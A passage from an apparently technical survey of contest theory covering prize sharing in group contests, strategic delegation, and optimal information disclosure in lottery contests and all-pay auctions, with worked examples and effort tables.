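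Whether the weaker member should get more depends on what the payment rewards. *Optimal prize allocations in group contests* (Trevisan, 2020) considers a manager who fixes in advance the share of the prize each member will receive if the group wins, regardless of who did the work. If the cost of effort is linear, as it is for the sales agents, only the member with the highest stake relative to cost makes any effort. The manager should therefore promise the whole prize to the most able member, since a share for anyone else would be wasted. The manager should spread the prize over several members only if marginal costs rise steeply enough.

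Díaz-García and colleagues leave contests with several principals for later work. Kuang, Lu and Zhu (2026) solve one such problem in *Dividing the Spoils*. Two teams meet in an odd number of separate battles, each between one player from each team, and the team that wins most of the battles wins the contest. Each manager divides a fixed fund among the team's players, who collect only if the team wins. Both managers divide their funds in the same proportions, even if one fund is larger, rather than concentrating on the battles that suit their own team. A battle's share is proportional to the product of three factors: how strongly relative effort affects its outcome, how close it is (the product of the two sides' chances of winning it), and how likely the other battles are to split evenly, so that it decides the contest. For example, if one team's chances in three lottery battles are 55%, 55%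 and 10%, both managers put three-sevenths of their fund on each of the close battles and one-seventh on the lopsided one. Because the rewards are fixed sums, the budget balances whatever the players do.

### Delegates with stakes of their own

A principal may also hire someone to compete in its place, as a litigant hires a lawyer. Baik, in *Equilibrium contingent compensation in contests with delegation*, credits Baik and Kim with bringing delegation into contest theory in 1997. They assumed fixed contracts that paid a delegate a flat fee plus a set fraction of the prize if it won, and they allowed that the delegate might be better at competing than the principal. They found that delegation increases total effort if only the side with the lower valuation delegates, and reduces it if only the other side or both sides do.

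Later models let the principal choose the contract and keep what it does not pay out, which changes the answer considerably. In Schoonbeek's *A delegated agent in a winner-take-all contest* (1999), one player hires a delegate against an opponent with the same valuation and ability. If the player is risk-neutral and the delegate has no better offer elsewhere, the best contract gives the delegate about 41% of the prize. The delegate wins only 29% of the time, and the player ends up with 17% of the prize's value on average, less than the 25% it would have made by competing in person. Delegation helps the player in this model only if the player is strongly risk-averse and the prize is large.

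The firm with two sales agents, by contrast, maximizes a profit that it then gives away entirely. That makes sense for a sports federation that wants its country to win, but less so for a firm with shareholders. If the firm instead maximized what it kept after commissions, it would offer commissions of only 0.611 and 0.335, land the client 52% of the time and keep 0.336 on average. It would pay out much less, but still divide the money in proportion to the square roots of the agents' costs.

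Both sides can gain if both have to use delegates. Wärneryd (2000), in *In Defense of Lawyers*, shows that two litigants may each prefer a rule that forces them to hire lawyers whose effort they cannot observe. In a lottery contest for a prize worth 1 to each side, each principal's best contract pays its delegate a third of the prize. Because the delegates compete for a third of the prize instead of all of it, total effort falls from 0.5 to 0.167, and each principal's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.333. In Wärneryd's model, the result is the same whether or not the sides can see each other's contracts. Baik and Kim (2014), in *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, study principals with different valuations and find that keeping contracts secret narrows the gap between what the two delegates stand to win.

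A principal can also change the stake without paying anyone, by choosing a representative who values the prize more or less than the principal does. Brandauer and Englmaier (2006), in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests Between Groups*, analyse a country whose median voter picks a politician to fight a lottery contest and bears the cost of the politician's effort. If the voter's valuation is a and the opposing politician's is b, the voter's ideal politician has a valuation of ab/(2b − a), or is the most extreme candidate available if b is so low that the formula calls for someone more extreme. A voter who values the prize more than the opposing politician does therefore picks someone who values it even more, while a voter who values it less picks someone who values it even less and so saves on effort. For example, a voter with a valuation of 1 wants a politician at 1.33 against an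 opponent at 0.8, but one at 0.75 against an opponent at 1.5.

If both countries choose at the same time and their median valuations differ, the country with the higher median appoints its most extreme candidate and the other backs down. With medians of 1 and 2, total effort drops from 0.667 to 0.5. Like the agents' commissions, these appointments give contestants different stakes from their principals, but here the principals take the effort of fighting into account, and the appointments reduce it.

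## Revealing one contestant's valuation to its rival in a lottery contest

In the promotion example, where A's valuation was 1 and B's was 1 or 4, saying nothing was best if promotion worked like a lottery contest. If A had valued promotion more, a different policy would have been best. Zhang and Zhou work out the best policy for any valuations in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, which they describe as the first application of Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to contests.

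The model has the same structure as the promotion example, except that B may have any number of possible valuations. Everyone knows A's valuation, but only B knows B's. The principal commits to a public signal about B's valuation, chosen to maximise total effort.

### Efforts when A is unsure about B

Let a be A's valuation, v B's valuation, x A's effort and y B's effort. B's best reply, as before, is y = √(vx) − x, which makes total effort √(vx). A doesn't know v and has to balance the cost of effort against its expected return, which gives a × E[y/(x + y)²] = 1, where E stands for the average over A's posterior. With B's reply put in, y/(x + y)² becomes 1/√(vx) − 1/v. Solving for √x then gives

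√x = E[1/√v] / (1/a + E[1/v])

Total effort is √v × √x for each v, so its expected value is

Expected total effort = E[√v] × E[1/√v] / (1/a + E[1/v])

In the promotion example this is 1.5 × 0.75/(1 + 0.625) ≈ 0.692, the earlier figure for revealing nothing. The formula holds as long as even the weakest possible B makes some effort, which requires A to spend less than B's lowest valuation.

### Two possible valuations

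Suppose that B's valuation is either l or h, where l < h. Zhang and Zhou show that full disclosure is best if a is at least √(lh), the geometric mean of B's two valuations, and that no disclosure is best if a is at most √(lh). They prove this by differentiating the effort formula twice with respect to A's belief. The second derivative always has the same sign as a − √(lh), so the curve is convex throughout or concave throughout, and its concave closure gives the best disclosure policy in each case.

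If A knows B's valuation v, A's effort x satisfies √x = a√v/(a + v). The geometric mean matters because A works equally hard against a weak B (v = l) and a strong one (v = h) exactly when a = √(lh), so what A learns makes no difference there. If a is higher, A works harder against the strong B, and if a is lower, A works harder against the weak B.

When A doesn't know v, √x is a weighted average of its two full-information levels. The weight on each valuation is proportional to its probability times (1/a + 1/v), so the weak B gets more weight than its probability.

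If A's valuation is below the geometric mean, disclosure makes A work harder against the weak B and less hard against the strong one, which hurts the principal in two ways. First, total effort is √v × √x, so A's effort adds more to the total when B is strong, but disclosure reduces A's effort in that case. Second, disclosure lowers the average of √x, because an uncertain A leans towards the effort it would choose against the weak B, which here is the higher level. If A's valuation is above the geometric mean, both effects are reversed.

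The same reasoning applies to any two messages. The message that makes a weak B more likely moves √x towards the level A would choose against the weak B. Merging the two messages therefore raises total effort if a is below √(lh) and lowers it if a is above. So the principal should merge messages until it discloses nothing in the first case, and split them until it discloses everything in the second.

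This comparison doesn't depend on the prior, so a firm can choose the right policy without knowing how likely B is to be strong, although the prior does affect how much the choice matters. When B's valuation is either 1 or 4, the geometric mean is 2, which is why silence was best when A's valuation was 1. If B's two valuations are equally likely and A's valuation is 2, total effort is exactly 1 under any signal. Raising A's valuation to 3 makes total effort 1.174 under silence and 1.232 under disclosure.

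Zhang and Zhou credit Denter and Sisak with finding the same threshold by comparing only full disclosure and silence. They add the result that no partly informative signal does better.

### Three or more possible valuations

With more than two possible valuations, the principal can usually do better than revealing everything or revealing nothing. A's belief then involves several probabilities, which complicates the problem, but it remains manageable because the principal never needs to pool more than two valuations in one message.

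Suppose that A's valuation a is 2.5 and B's valuation v is 1, 4 or 9 with equal probability. If the firm reveals nothing, A chooses its effort x so that the average of 1/√v − √x(1/a + 1/v) is zero, which gives √x = 0.716. At that effort, the expression is −0.002 when v is 1, 0.035 when v is 4 and −0.033 when v is 9. The possibility that v is 4 therefore raises A's effort, and the possibilities that it is 1 or 9 lower it.

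Instead of staying silent, the firm could send one of two messages. It would send the first whenever B's valuation is 1 and in 6% of the cases where it is 4. It would send the second whenever B's valuation is 9 and in the other 94% of the cases where it is 4. Within each message, A's reasons to raise effort and to lower it balance out, so A works exactly as hard as before and total effort stays at 1.432. The firm can split any larger pool of valuations in the same way. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* makes this argument for a wide class of problems in which the listener makes a single choice of how much to do.

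Once the firm has split the pool into pairs, it can usually raise total effort. Here the first message pools 1 with 4, and their geometric mean is below A's valuation, so separating them raises total effort to 1.433. Zhang and Zhou prove that pooling four or more valuations is never optimal, so with that many valuations some signal always yields more effort than telling A nothing. Pooling three can be optimal only if A's valuation equals the product of their square roots divided by the sum of their square roots. For 1, 4 and 9 that value is 1, and the firm does best to tell A nothing if A's valuation is exactly 1.

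Their procedure for finding the best signal has three steps:

1. Compare A's valuation with the geometric mean of every pair of B's valuations. If A's valuation is at least as high, never pool that pair.
2. Reveal every valuation that now has no possible partner. These are the valuations no higher than a² divided by B's highest valuation.
3. Allow one message for each remaining pair. Choose how often to send each message, and the odds within it, to maximise total effort while keeping the posteriors Bayes-plausible.

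One message per pair is enough in the last step, because merging two messages about a pair worth pooling always raises total effort.

Sometimes the first two steps are enough to find the optimal policy. If A's valuation is at least the geometric mean of B's two highest possible valuations, the principal should disclose everything. If it is lower than that, but above the geometric mean of B's highest and third-highest possible valuations, the principal should pool the top two and reveal the rest. For example, if B's valuation can be 1, 4 or 9, the principal should pool 4 and 9 when A's valuation is between 3 and 6.

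A's valuation of 2.5 falls just outside that range. The firm must keep B's valuations of 1 and 4 apart but can pool either with 9, so it needs only two messages, "1 or 9" and "4 or 9". It then has to choose how often to send each message when B's valuation is 9. It does best by sending "1 or 9" in 67.2% of those cases and "4 or 9" in the other 32.8%.

| Message | How often | A's posterior | A's effort | B's effort | Expected total effort |
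|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 9" | 55.7% | 59.8% on 1, 40.2% on 9 | 0.493 | 0.209 at 1, 1.613 at 9 | 1.266 |
| "4 or 9" | 44.3% | 75.3% on 4, 24.7% on 9 | 0.555 | 0.935 at 4, 1.680 at 9 | 1.675 |

Every effort in the table is positive, so the formula applies. On average, total effort is 1.447.

| Policy | Total effort |
|---|---|
| Disclose B's valuation | 1.403 |
| Say nothing | 1.432 |
| Reveal only whether B is at 1 | 1.434 |
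| Reveal only whether B is at 4 | 1.443 |
| Optimal signal | 1.447 |

The optimal signal gains only 1.1% over silence and 3.1% over full disclosure. The firm can get about three-quarters of the gain over silence without randomising, by announcing only whether B's valuation is 4. If A knew B's valuation, it would spend 0.592 when that valuation is 4, 0.510 when it is 1 and 0.425 when it is 9. The firm therefore wants to hide a valuation of 9 from A, and it can do so by making the same announcement for 9 as for 1 while revealing a valuation of 4.

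In this example, a firm that can choose only between full disclosure and silence should disclose when A's valuation exceeds about 2.81. Unlike the threshold for two valuations, this cutoff depends on the prior. The closing remarks of the paper's 2014 version state that full disclosure is better when A's valuation is below a cutoff, but it should be above.

### When a weak B gives up

The 2014 version shows that every possible B makes an effort if the reciprocal of B's lowest valuation is at most the sum of the reciprocals of A's valuation and B's highest. The paper's example doesn't meet this sufficient condition, since 1 is more than 0.4 + 0.11. Clark and Kundu (2021), in *Partial Information Disclosure in a Contest*, give a sharper test. When B's valuation is 1, 4 or 9, every possible B makes an effort under every possible belief as long as A's valuation is below 4, which it is in the example.

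The results change above that level, even with only two possible valuations. Suppose B's valuation is again 1 or 4. If A doesn't know which and spends more than 1, a B with valuation 1 does best to give up. Under Clark and Kundu's formula, full disclosure remains best until A's valuation reaches 8. Beyond that, the best policy depends on the prior and may be partial disclosure.

In one example, A's valuation is 16 and B has a 30% chance of being strong. Total effort is 1.619 if the firm always reveals B's type and 1.488 if it says nothing. It rises to 1.716 if the firm says "strong" whenever B is strong and also 2/7 of the time when B is weak. The best version of this rule says "strong" about 32% of the time when B is weak, which gives 1.717. If the chance that B is strong is above about 57%, saying nothing is best.

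The firm gains from making A overspend against a weak B. If A knows that B is weak, they spend only 0.94 in total. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong, A alone spends 1.99, which more than makes up for the weak B spending nothing.

Clark and Kundu also conjecture that, with three valuations, the best signal may have to pool more than two of them when some Bs give up. The splitting argument rules this out, because A's effort still has to satisfy a single condition and B's effort still depends only on B's valuation and A's effort. The principal can therefore split any larger pool into pairs without changing anyone's effort. In their own example, pooling in pairs does better than the signal they construct. A's valuation is 16, and B's is 1, 4 or 9 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Expected total effort is 3.546 under full disclosure, 3.531 under no disclosure, and 3.609 under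 their signal, which pools up to three valuations. The principal can get 3.671 with two messages, sending the first whenever B's valuation is 4 and 74% of the time when it is 1, and the second otherwise.

### B's valuation on a continuous scale

Real valuations rarely take only two or three values. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* treats A as the only contestant receiving information and includes B's response in the principal's payoff. The preferences are non-linear because A's effort depends on more than the average of B's valuation. If A's valuation is 1, its effort is 0.213 when B's valuation is equally likely to be 1 or 4, but 0.204 when B's valuation is certain to be 2.5.

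Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2023), in *Persuasion and Matching*, extend the result to continuous valuations in three cases:

- If B's valuation never exceeds A's, the principal should disclose everything. Every pair then has a geometric mean below A's valuation, so no pair is worth pooling.
- If B's valuation always lies between A's and three times A's, the principal should pool B's valuations in pairs, and A works hardest after messages about the moderate ones.
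- If B's valuation is always more than three times A's, the principal should again pool in pairs, but A works hardest after messages about the extremes.

When pooling is best, the principal pools the highest valuation with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on until it reaches a single valuation in the middle, which it reveals. The figure of three comes from the condition for pooling three valuations. When the three are nearly equal, the product of their square roots divided by the sum of their square roots is about a third of their common value.

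A sales manager would struggle to explain a rule that puts the best and worst employees in one category and the average ones in another. The authors say that such signals are not always realistic, citing a bank stress test that pools only the strongest and weakest banks. The manager may not lose much by ignoring the rule. Suppose that A's valuation is 1 and B's is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 16. Pooling 88% of the 4s with the 16s, and the other 4s with the 9s, gives expected total effort of 0.9495. Disclosing nothing gives 0.9493, and full disclosure only 0.880. When A is much weaker than any possible B, most of the principal's benefit comes from not disclosing everything.

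### When both valuations are private

In many contests, the principal knows something about each contestant that its rival does not. In *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, Serena (2021) studies two contestants whose types are independently high with probability p and low otherwise. The types are costs of effort, which work like valuations. Each contestant knows only its own type. The principal commits to a rule for whether to reveal both types when both are high, when both are low, and when they differ.

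Contests of this kind have no general formula for equilibrium efforts. Serena instead finds a relation between the two types' efforts that holds under each policy, and shows how each type's effort responds to what the other believes. The results hold for the lottery contest and for Tullock contests in which the chance of winning depends on effort raised to a power below 1.

If the principal can only disclose always or never, always disclosing gives more total effort when high types are more common than low ones, and never disclosing gives more when they are less common. The two policies give equal effort at p = 1/2. The prior therefore matters here, although it did not when A's valuation was public and B's took two values. This is consistent with the earlier result. A high type's valuation is above the geometric mean of the two and a low type's is below it, so by Zhang and Zhou's threshold,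 total effort is higher when high types are informed and low types are not. A principal who must use one policy for both types does better with the one that suits the more common type.

A principal who can make disclosure depend on the contestants' types does better. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the best rule is to reveal the types only when both are high. The worst is to reveal them only when both are low. Total effort in a lottery contest with valuations of 1 and 4 and p = 1/2 is as follows.

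| The firm reveals both valuations | Both high | One of each | Both low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when both are high | 2.000 | 0.925 | 0.428 | 1.069 |
| Always | 2.000 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.025 |
| Never | 1.640 | 1.025 | 0.410 | 1.025 |
| Only when both are low | 1.481 | 0.860 | 0.500 | 0.925 |

Under the best rule, the firm makes an announcement when both candidates are high and otherwise says nothing. A high candidate therefore always knows whether its rival is high or low, while a low candidate never hears an announcement and cannot tell. When the candidates differ, the low one thinks its rival may also be low and spends 0.214, compared with 0.160 if it knew the truth. The high one knows this and spends 0.711 instead of 0.640.

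Complete silence would also leave the low candidate unsure of its rival's valuation, but the high candidate would be unsure too. The high candidate would then spend 0.820 in case the rival was also high, and expecting that much effort would discourage the low candidate, who would spend 0.205. Silence produces the most effort when the candidates differ, 1.025, but this gain is smaller than the loss when both are high, because neither then knows that the contest is even. The drawback of the best rule is that two low candidates together spend 0.428 instead of the 0.500 they would spend if they knew they were evenly matched.

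When p = 1/2, the rule raises total effort by 4.3% compared with always or never disclosing. The gain is smaller when one type is more common. At p = 1/4, total effort is 0.750 under the rule and 0.737 with no disclosure. At p = 3/4, it is 1.476 under the rule and 1.456 with full disclosure.

Serena's rules do not allow random messages, which Zhang and Zhou's optimal signal needs, so a more elaborate signal might do even better. But contestants can check whether the principal has followed Serena's simpler rules. Serena also assumes that both contestants take part whatever the policy, and suggests that concealment might keep low types from entering.

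The ranking also depends on the principal's objective. A government that wants to minimise lobbying should reverse it and reveal the types only when both are low. A principal who wants a high type to win, and can only disclose always or never, should always disclose when high types are less common than low types and never disclose when they are more common. This is the opposite of the policy that maximises effort. The form of contest also matters. Serena notes from earlier work that never disclosing produces more effort than always disclosing in all-pay auctions.

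## Public signals in all-pay auctions when both valuations are private

When the hardest worker was certain to be promoted and only B's valuation was private, the firm did best by publishing it. If both candidates have private, independent valuations, publishing them produces less total effort than saying nothing, and a partly informative signal produces more than either. Kuang and colleagues work out the best public signal for an all-pay auction between two players, each with a low or high valuation.

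In Kuang and colleagues' model, each player knows only its own valuation. (Sorokin and Matros note that if neither player knew its own, the principal would do best to disclose nothing.) The principal commits to a public signal about the pair of valuations that treats the two players alike. Kuang and colleagues leave out private messages because separate work by Kuang found that they add nothing in a two-player all-pay auction.

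The two valuations may be correlated. They will tend to match if the appeal of the senior post depends on news that reaches both candidates, and to differ if the firm likes to shortlist contrasting candidates.

### How correlation changes the contest

Let the low valuation be 1 and the high valuation d, and call players low or high accordingly. Pr(low | high) is the probability that a high player assigns to its rival being low, and the other combinations are defined similarly. Kuang and colleagues use the equilibrium that Liu and Chen derived in *A symmetric two-player all-pay contest with correlated information*, which takes one of three forms depending on the correlation.

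If the correlation is mild or zero, low and high players choose from separate ranges of effort. A low player picks an effort at random between 0 and Pr(low | low). A high player picks one at random between that level and Pr(low | low) + d × Pr(high | high). High players therefore always beat low ones, and the prize never goes to the player who values it less. Low players break even on average. A high player could spend exactly Pr(low | low) and win whenever its rival is low, so its expected profit is

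d × Pr(low | high) − Pr(low | low)

The ranges overlap if the correlation is strongly negative, meaning that d × Pr(high | high) is less than Pr(high | low). A high player then thinks its rival is probably low and has little reason to spend much, so low players find it worthwhile to try to outspend it. Neither type spends more than 1, so a high player can win for certain by spending 1. This gives it a profit of d − 1, the most it can make in any of the three cases. Low players break even, though they sometimes beat high players.

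Under strong positive correlation, d × Pr(low | high) is less than Pr(low | low). A low player expects a low rival and competes hard, while a high player expects a high rival and has little chance of an easy win. High players would lose money on average if they always outspent low ones, so they sometimes spend less. The spending ranges overlap again, low players sometimes beat high ones, and neither type makes a profit on average.

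Suppose the promotion is worth either 1 or 2 to each candidate, with equal probability. Then only the probability that the two valuations match can vary.

| Probability of a match | Correlation | Total effort | Contestants' surplus | Value lost when a low player beats a high one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong negative | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | Strong negative | 0.786 | 1.000 | 0.114 |
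| 1/3 | Border with mild | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 1.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2/3 | Border with strong positive | 1.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Strong positive | 1.571 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 1 | Perfect | 1.500 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the last three columns add up to the expected value of the promotion to whichever candidate values it more. Total effort cannot exceed this sum, because candidates would stay out of the contest if they expected competing to leave them worse off.

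### The ridge

Total effort reaches this upper bound when the probability of a match is 2/3. The promotion goes to the candidate who values it more, and on average both candidates exert effort worth as much as they expect to win. Kuang and colleagues call the beliefs at this border the ridge because of their shape on a three-dimensional graph of total effort.

The high player's profit explains why the ridge lies at the border. With valuations of 1 and 2 and mild correlation, this profit is 2 minus three times the probability that the players' valuations match. More correlation reduces it because a high player is less likely to meet a low rival, and because low players spend more when they expect low rivals. The profit reaches zero when the probability of a match is 2/3. At that point the ranges of effort do not yet overlap, so the prize still goes to a player with the highest valuation. Further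 correlation makes the ranges overlap, so a low player sometimes beats a high one and some of the prize's value is lost. The principal gains nothing in return, because the players have no profit left to lose.

Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, describe the same balance. A high valuation makes winning worth more, but with positive correlation it also means tougher competition. On the ridge, these effects cancel out:

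d = Pr(low | low) / Pr(low | high)

If both valuations are equally likely, this requires a match with probability d/(d + 1). The ridge requires more correlation when the valuations are further apart. With valuations of 1 and 4, for example, the probability of a match must be 80%.

Perfect correlation also gives the principal the whole surplus, since two players who know their valuations are equal compete away the full value of the prize. But total effort is only 1.5 in that row of the table, compared with 1.667 on the ridge, because both candidates have low valuations half the time and the firm can then get no more than 1.

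### Revealing all of a pair or none of it

If the valuations are instead independent, they match half the time, and total effort is at most 7/4. In *Ranking Disclosure Policies in All-Pay Auctions*, Lu, Ma and Wang (2018) compare the four policies that Serena studied for lottery contests. Kuang and colleagues calculate the total effort for this example, and the other columns follow from the equilibrium.

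| The firm reveals both valuations | Total effort | Contestants' surplus | Value lost when a low player beats a high one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5/4 = 1.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Only when both are high | 7/6 = 1.167 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| Always | 9/8 = 1.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Only when both are low | 3/4 = 0.750 | 1.000 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues find that this ranking of the rules by total effort holds for any probability of a high valuation. Revealing the valuations only when both are high is the best rule in a lottery contest, but it ranks second in the all-pay auction.

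Contestants expect the same surplus with no disclosure as with full disclosure, so total effort differs only because the prize sometimes goes to the contestant who values it less. The two contestants' valuations differ half the time. In those contests, the one with the lower valuation wins a quarter of the time under full disclosure and never wins under no disclosure.

In the earlier all-pay example, A's valuation was public. When the principal disclosed nothing, A feared that B might be strong and often gave up even when B was weak. The weak B therefore made a profit that disclosure would have removed. When both valuations are private, a player with a low valuation breaks even with or without disclosure, so there is no such profit to remove.

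Revealing valuations only when both are low is the worst policy, because a low-valuation player who hears nothing then knows that its rival's valuation is high and gives up. A high-valuation player can therefore win with a small bid whenever its rival's valuation is low.

*Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) also finds that full disclosure produces less total effort than no disclosure in contests between individuals who first decide whether to enter.

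### The best signal in the example

The firm can do better by revealing some of the unequal pairs than by revealing nothing. In Kuang and colleagues' solution, it announces "equal" whenever the valuations match and for half of the pairs that differ, and "unequal" for the other half.

| Pair of valuations | Prior | After "equal" | After "unequal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
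| Both 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

The firm says "equal" three-quarters of the time. The probability of a match is then 2/3, which puts the candidates' beliefs on the ridge. A low candidate spends between 0 and 2/3, and a high one between 2/3 and 2. Their efforts average 1/3 and 4/3, and since each candidate is equally likely to be low or high, expected total effort is 5/3. After "unequal", each candidate can work out the other's valuation from its own. They play the all-pay auction with public valuations of 1 and 2, in which total effort is 3/4. On average,

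Expected total effort = 3/4 × 5/3 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 23/16 ≈ 1.438

This is 15% more than with no disclosure. The contestants' surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and 0.063 is lost because a low-valuation contestant sometimes wins after the signal "unequal".

Starting from no disclosure shows why the firm should reveal exactly half of the unequal pairs. As long as the correlation is mild, total effort is 2.5 times the probability of a match. If the firm removes some unequal pairs from the "equal" message, it sends that message less often, but a match becomes more likely after it in the same proportion. The message therefore still contributes 1.25 to expected total effort, and the revealed pairs add 0.75 each time they occur.

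This stops working once the belief after "equal" reaches the ridge. If the firm reveals more than half of the unequal pairs, high candidates sometimes choose low efforts, and the "equal" message's contribution to total effort falls quickly. Total effort is 1.363 when the firm reveals 60% of the unequal pairs and 1.400 when it reveals 40%. A firm that is unsure of the exact proportion should therefore reveal too few rather than too many.

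The concave closure gives the same answer. On a plot of total effort against the probability of a match, the closure is a straight line from 0.75 at probability 0 to 1.667 at probability 2/3, and its value at 1/2 is 1.438.

Kuang and colleagues say that the firm "misreports" an unequal pair when it announces "equal", but the firm commits to its signaling rule in advance, and the signal works without fooling the contestants. Without commitment, the firm would always say "equal", because an unequal pair exerts an average total effort of 5/3 after that message and only 3/4 after "unequal". The message would then carry no information, and total effort would return to 1.25.

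### The best signal for other priors

If the valuations have a strong positive correlation, the principal can always reach the upper bound by ensuring that every message either puts beliefs on the ridge or makes a match certain. For example, suppose that the valuations match 80% of the time, with both kinds of match equally likely. The principal can reveal the valuations in half of the cases where they match and send a single vague message otherwise. It then sends the vague message 60% of the time, and the probability of a match after that message is 2/3. Total effort is 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 5/3 = 1.6, compared with 1.571 if the principal reveals nothing. Infinitely many other signals produce the same total effort.

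The candidates expect no surplus in this case, whether or not the firm sends a signal. Kuang and colleagues assume that both take part anyway, but if applying had even a small cost, a candidate would be better off not applying.

When valuations are mildly or negatively correlated, the principal generally cannot reach the upper bound. Beliefs that give the principal the whole surplus all have at least as much positive correlation as the ridge, so they cannot average to a prior with less. The best signal then has two messages. One puts beliefs on the ridge, and the other rules out both players having high valuations.

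Kuang and colleagues prove this by eliminating every other belief. As the probability that both players are high rises from zero to its level on the ridge, with the probability that both are low held fixed, total effort at any point in between lies below the straight line joining the two ends. The principal therefore gains by splitting any belief in between into the two end points. It never needs two messages that rule out a high pair, because total effort is concave among such beliefs and merging them raises it. It also needs only one belief on the ridge, because replacing two with one lets it send the message that rules out a high pair less often, and it does not get the whole surplus under that message.

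The best signal is unique for these priors. Finding it requires searching over only one number, the probability that both players have low valuations after the message that rules out both having high valuations. In the worked example that probability was zero, but it can be positive. The figures below come from applying this procedure to independent valuations of 1 and 2.

| Probability that each candidate is high | Full disclosure | No disclosure | Best signal | Upper bound |
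|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.960 | 1.040 | 1.079 | 1.360 |
| 50% | 1.125 | 1.250 | 1.438 | 1.750 |
| 80% | 1.560 | 1.640 | 1.819 | 1.960 |

The best signal is more complicated when high valuations are rare. If 20% of valuations are high, the firm sends the ridge message for every high pair, 44% of low pairs and 20% of unequal pairs, and the other message for the rest. This raises total effort by less than 4% compared with revealing nothing. If 80% of valuations are high, the firm follows the rule from the worked example, except that it reveals 35% of the unequal pairs instead of half, which raises total effort by 11%.

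The gain can be much larger under negative correlation. Suppose the candidates' valuations match only 20% of the time, again with both kinds of match equally likely. The firm should reveal seven-eighths of the unequal pairs and say "equal" otherwise, which leads to the same two posteriors as before. Total effort rises by 30%, from 0.786 under silence to 1.025. (The working paper gives 0.727 for silence, but its formula gives 0.786.) Full disclosure, at 0.900, also does better than silence for this prior. Silence beats full disclosure in the independent case, but this result doesn't extend to contestants the principal has picked for their differences.

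Revealing nothing is optimal for only three kinds of priors: those already on the ridge, those under which the two valuations are certain to match, and those that rule out both players having high valuations.

### Revealing which distribution the valuations come from

A principal may know which distribution the contestants' valuations come from without knowing either contestant's valuation. *Optimal Disclosure of Value Distribution Information in All-pay Auctions* (Lu and Wang, 2019) studies a principal who can disclose only which of two distributions applies. Each player knows its own valuation but not the distribution.

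Suppose the firm promotes from an annual intake. In a strong year 90% of candidates have a valuation of 2, and in a weak year only 10% do. The rest have a valuation of 1. Strong and weak years are equally common. Within a given year the two candidates' valuations are independent, but a candidate who doesn't know what kind of year it is will take its own high valuation as a sign that the year is strong and that its rival's valuation is probably high too. From the candidates' point of view, the valuations are therefore positively correlated, and they match 82% of the time.

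Telling the candidates about the year weakens this correlation, because once a candidate knows the year, its own valuation reveals nothing more about its rival's. The effect on the firm depends on which side of the ridge the prior lies. If the correlation is strong, weakening it a little stops low-valuation candidates from beating high-valuation ones, and the firm still takes the whole surplus. If the correlation is already mild, the prize always goes to a candidate with the highest valuation, and weakening the correlation further only leaves high-valuation candidates with more profit.

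Lu and Wang find that the principal should disclose nothing if the correlation is mild. If it is strong, the principal should use two messages that bring beliefs to the two points at which the correlation turns from strong to mild. In the example, those points are a 12.9% and a 98.4% chance that the year is strong. The firm can reach them by announcing "weak" in 98.6% of weak years and 14.6% of strong ones, and "strong" otherwise.

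| What the firm does | Total effort |
|---|---|
| Reveals the kind of year | 1.410 |
| Says nothing | 1.562 |
| Uses the best signal | 1.590 |

The last figure is the upper bound, so the firm has extracted everything available without looking at either candidate's file. It gains only 1.8% over revealing nothing, and would lose far more than that by revealing the kind of year outright.

Lu and Wang also give a cutoff for the ratio of the high valuation to the low one, above which the principal should disclose nothing whatever the prior. If α is the probability of a high valuation in a strong year and β the probability of a low one in a weak year, then

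Cutoff = 1 + (√α − √(1 − β))² / ((1 − α)β)

When α and β are both 90%, the cutoff is 5.4, so the firm may gain from disclosure at a ratio of 2. When both are 70%, the cutoff is only 1.4, so at the same ratio the firm should never reveal anything about the year.

In this second case, a firm with access to the files can still raise total effort by revealing some unequal pairs, as Kuang and colleagues propose. When strong and weak years are equally common, the candidates' valuations match 58% of the time. Total effort is then 1.450 if the firm says nothing, and revealing some unequal pairs can raise it to 1.548. Information about the pair can make the valuations seem more alike after one message and less alike after another, which information about the year cannot do.

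### More valuations and more players

Kuang and colleagues extend the ridge to any finite number of possible valuations. The two players' valuations are on the ridge if, for every valuation w, the expected gain from beating a rival whose valuation is w is the same for a player with valuation w as for a player with any higher valuation. Whatever the probability of each valuation for a single player, exactly one symmetric way of correlating the two players' valuations meets this condition.

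Take valuations of 2, 3 and 6, each with probability 1/3. The ridge then requires these probabilities for the two players' valuations:

| | Rival at 2 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player at 2 | 9/54 | 6/54 | 3/54 |
| Player at 3 | 6/54 | 8/54 | 4/54 |
| Player at 6 | 3/54 | 4/54 | 11/54 |

A player with valuation 2 meets a rival with valuation 2 half the time, so beating such rivals is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1. Beating them is also worth 1 to a player with valuation 3, who meets them a third of the time (1/3 × 3), and to a player with valuation 6, who meets them a sixth of the time (1/6 × 6). Players with valuation 2 exert effort between 0 and 1, those with valuation 3 between 1 and 7/3, and those with valuation 6 between 7/3 and 6. Every player breaks even on average, the player with the higher valuation always wins, and total effort averages 4.22, the expected value of the higher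 valuation.

Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2024), in *Ridge distributions and information design in simultaneous all-pay auction contests*, the published version of the working paper, show that the principal can also take the whole surplus when the prior is a mixture of a ridge distribution and a perfectly correlated one. For priors with less correlation, the two-message result covers only the case of two possible valuations. With more than two valuations, even the contest that follows a message is hard to solve. Rentschler and Turocy (2016), in *Two-bidder all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations, including the highly competitive case*, give a method for constructing every symmetric equilibrium, but the search can be complex, and a player may randomise over several separate ranges of effort.

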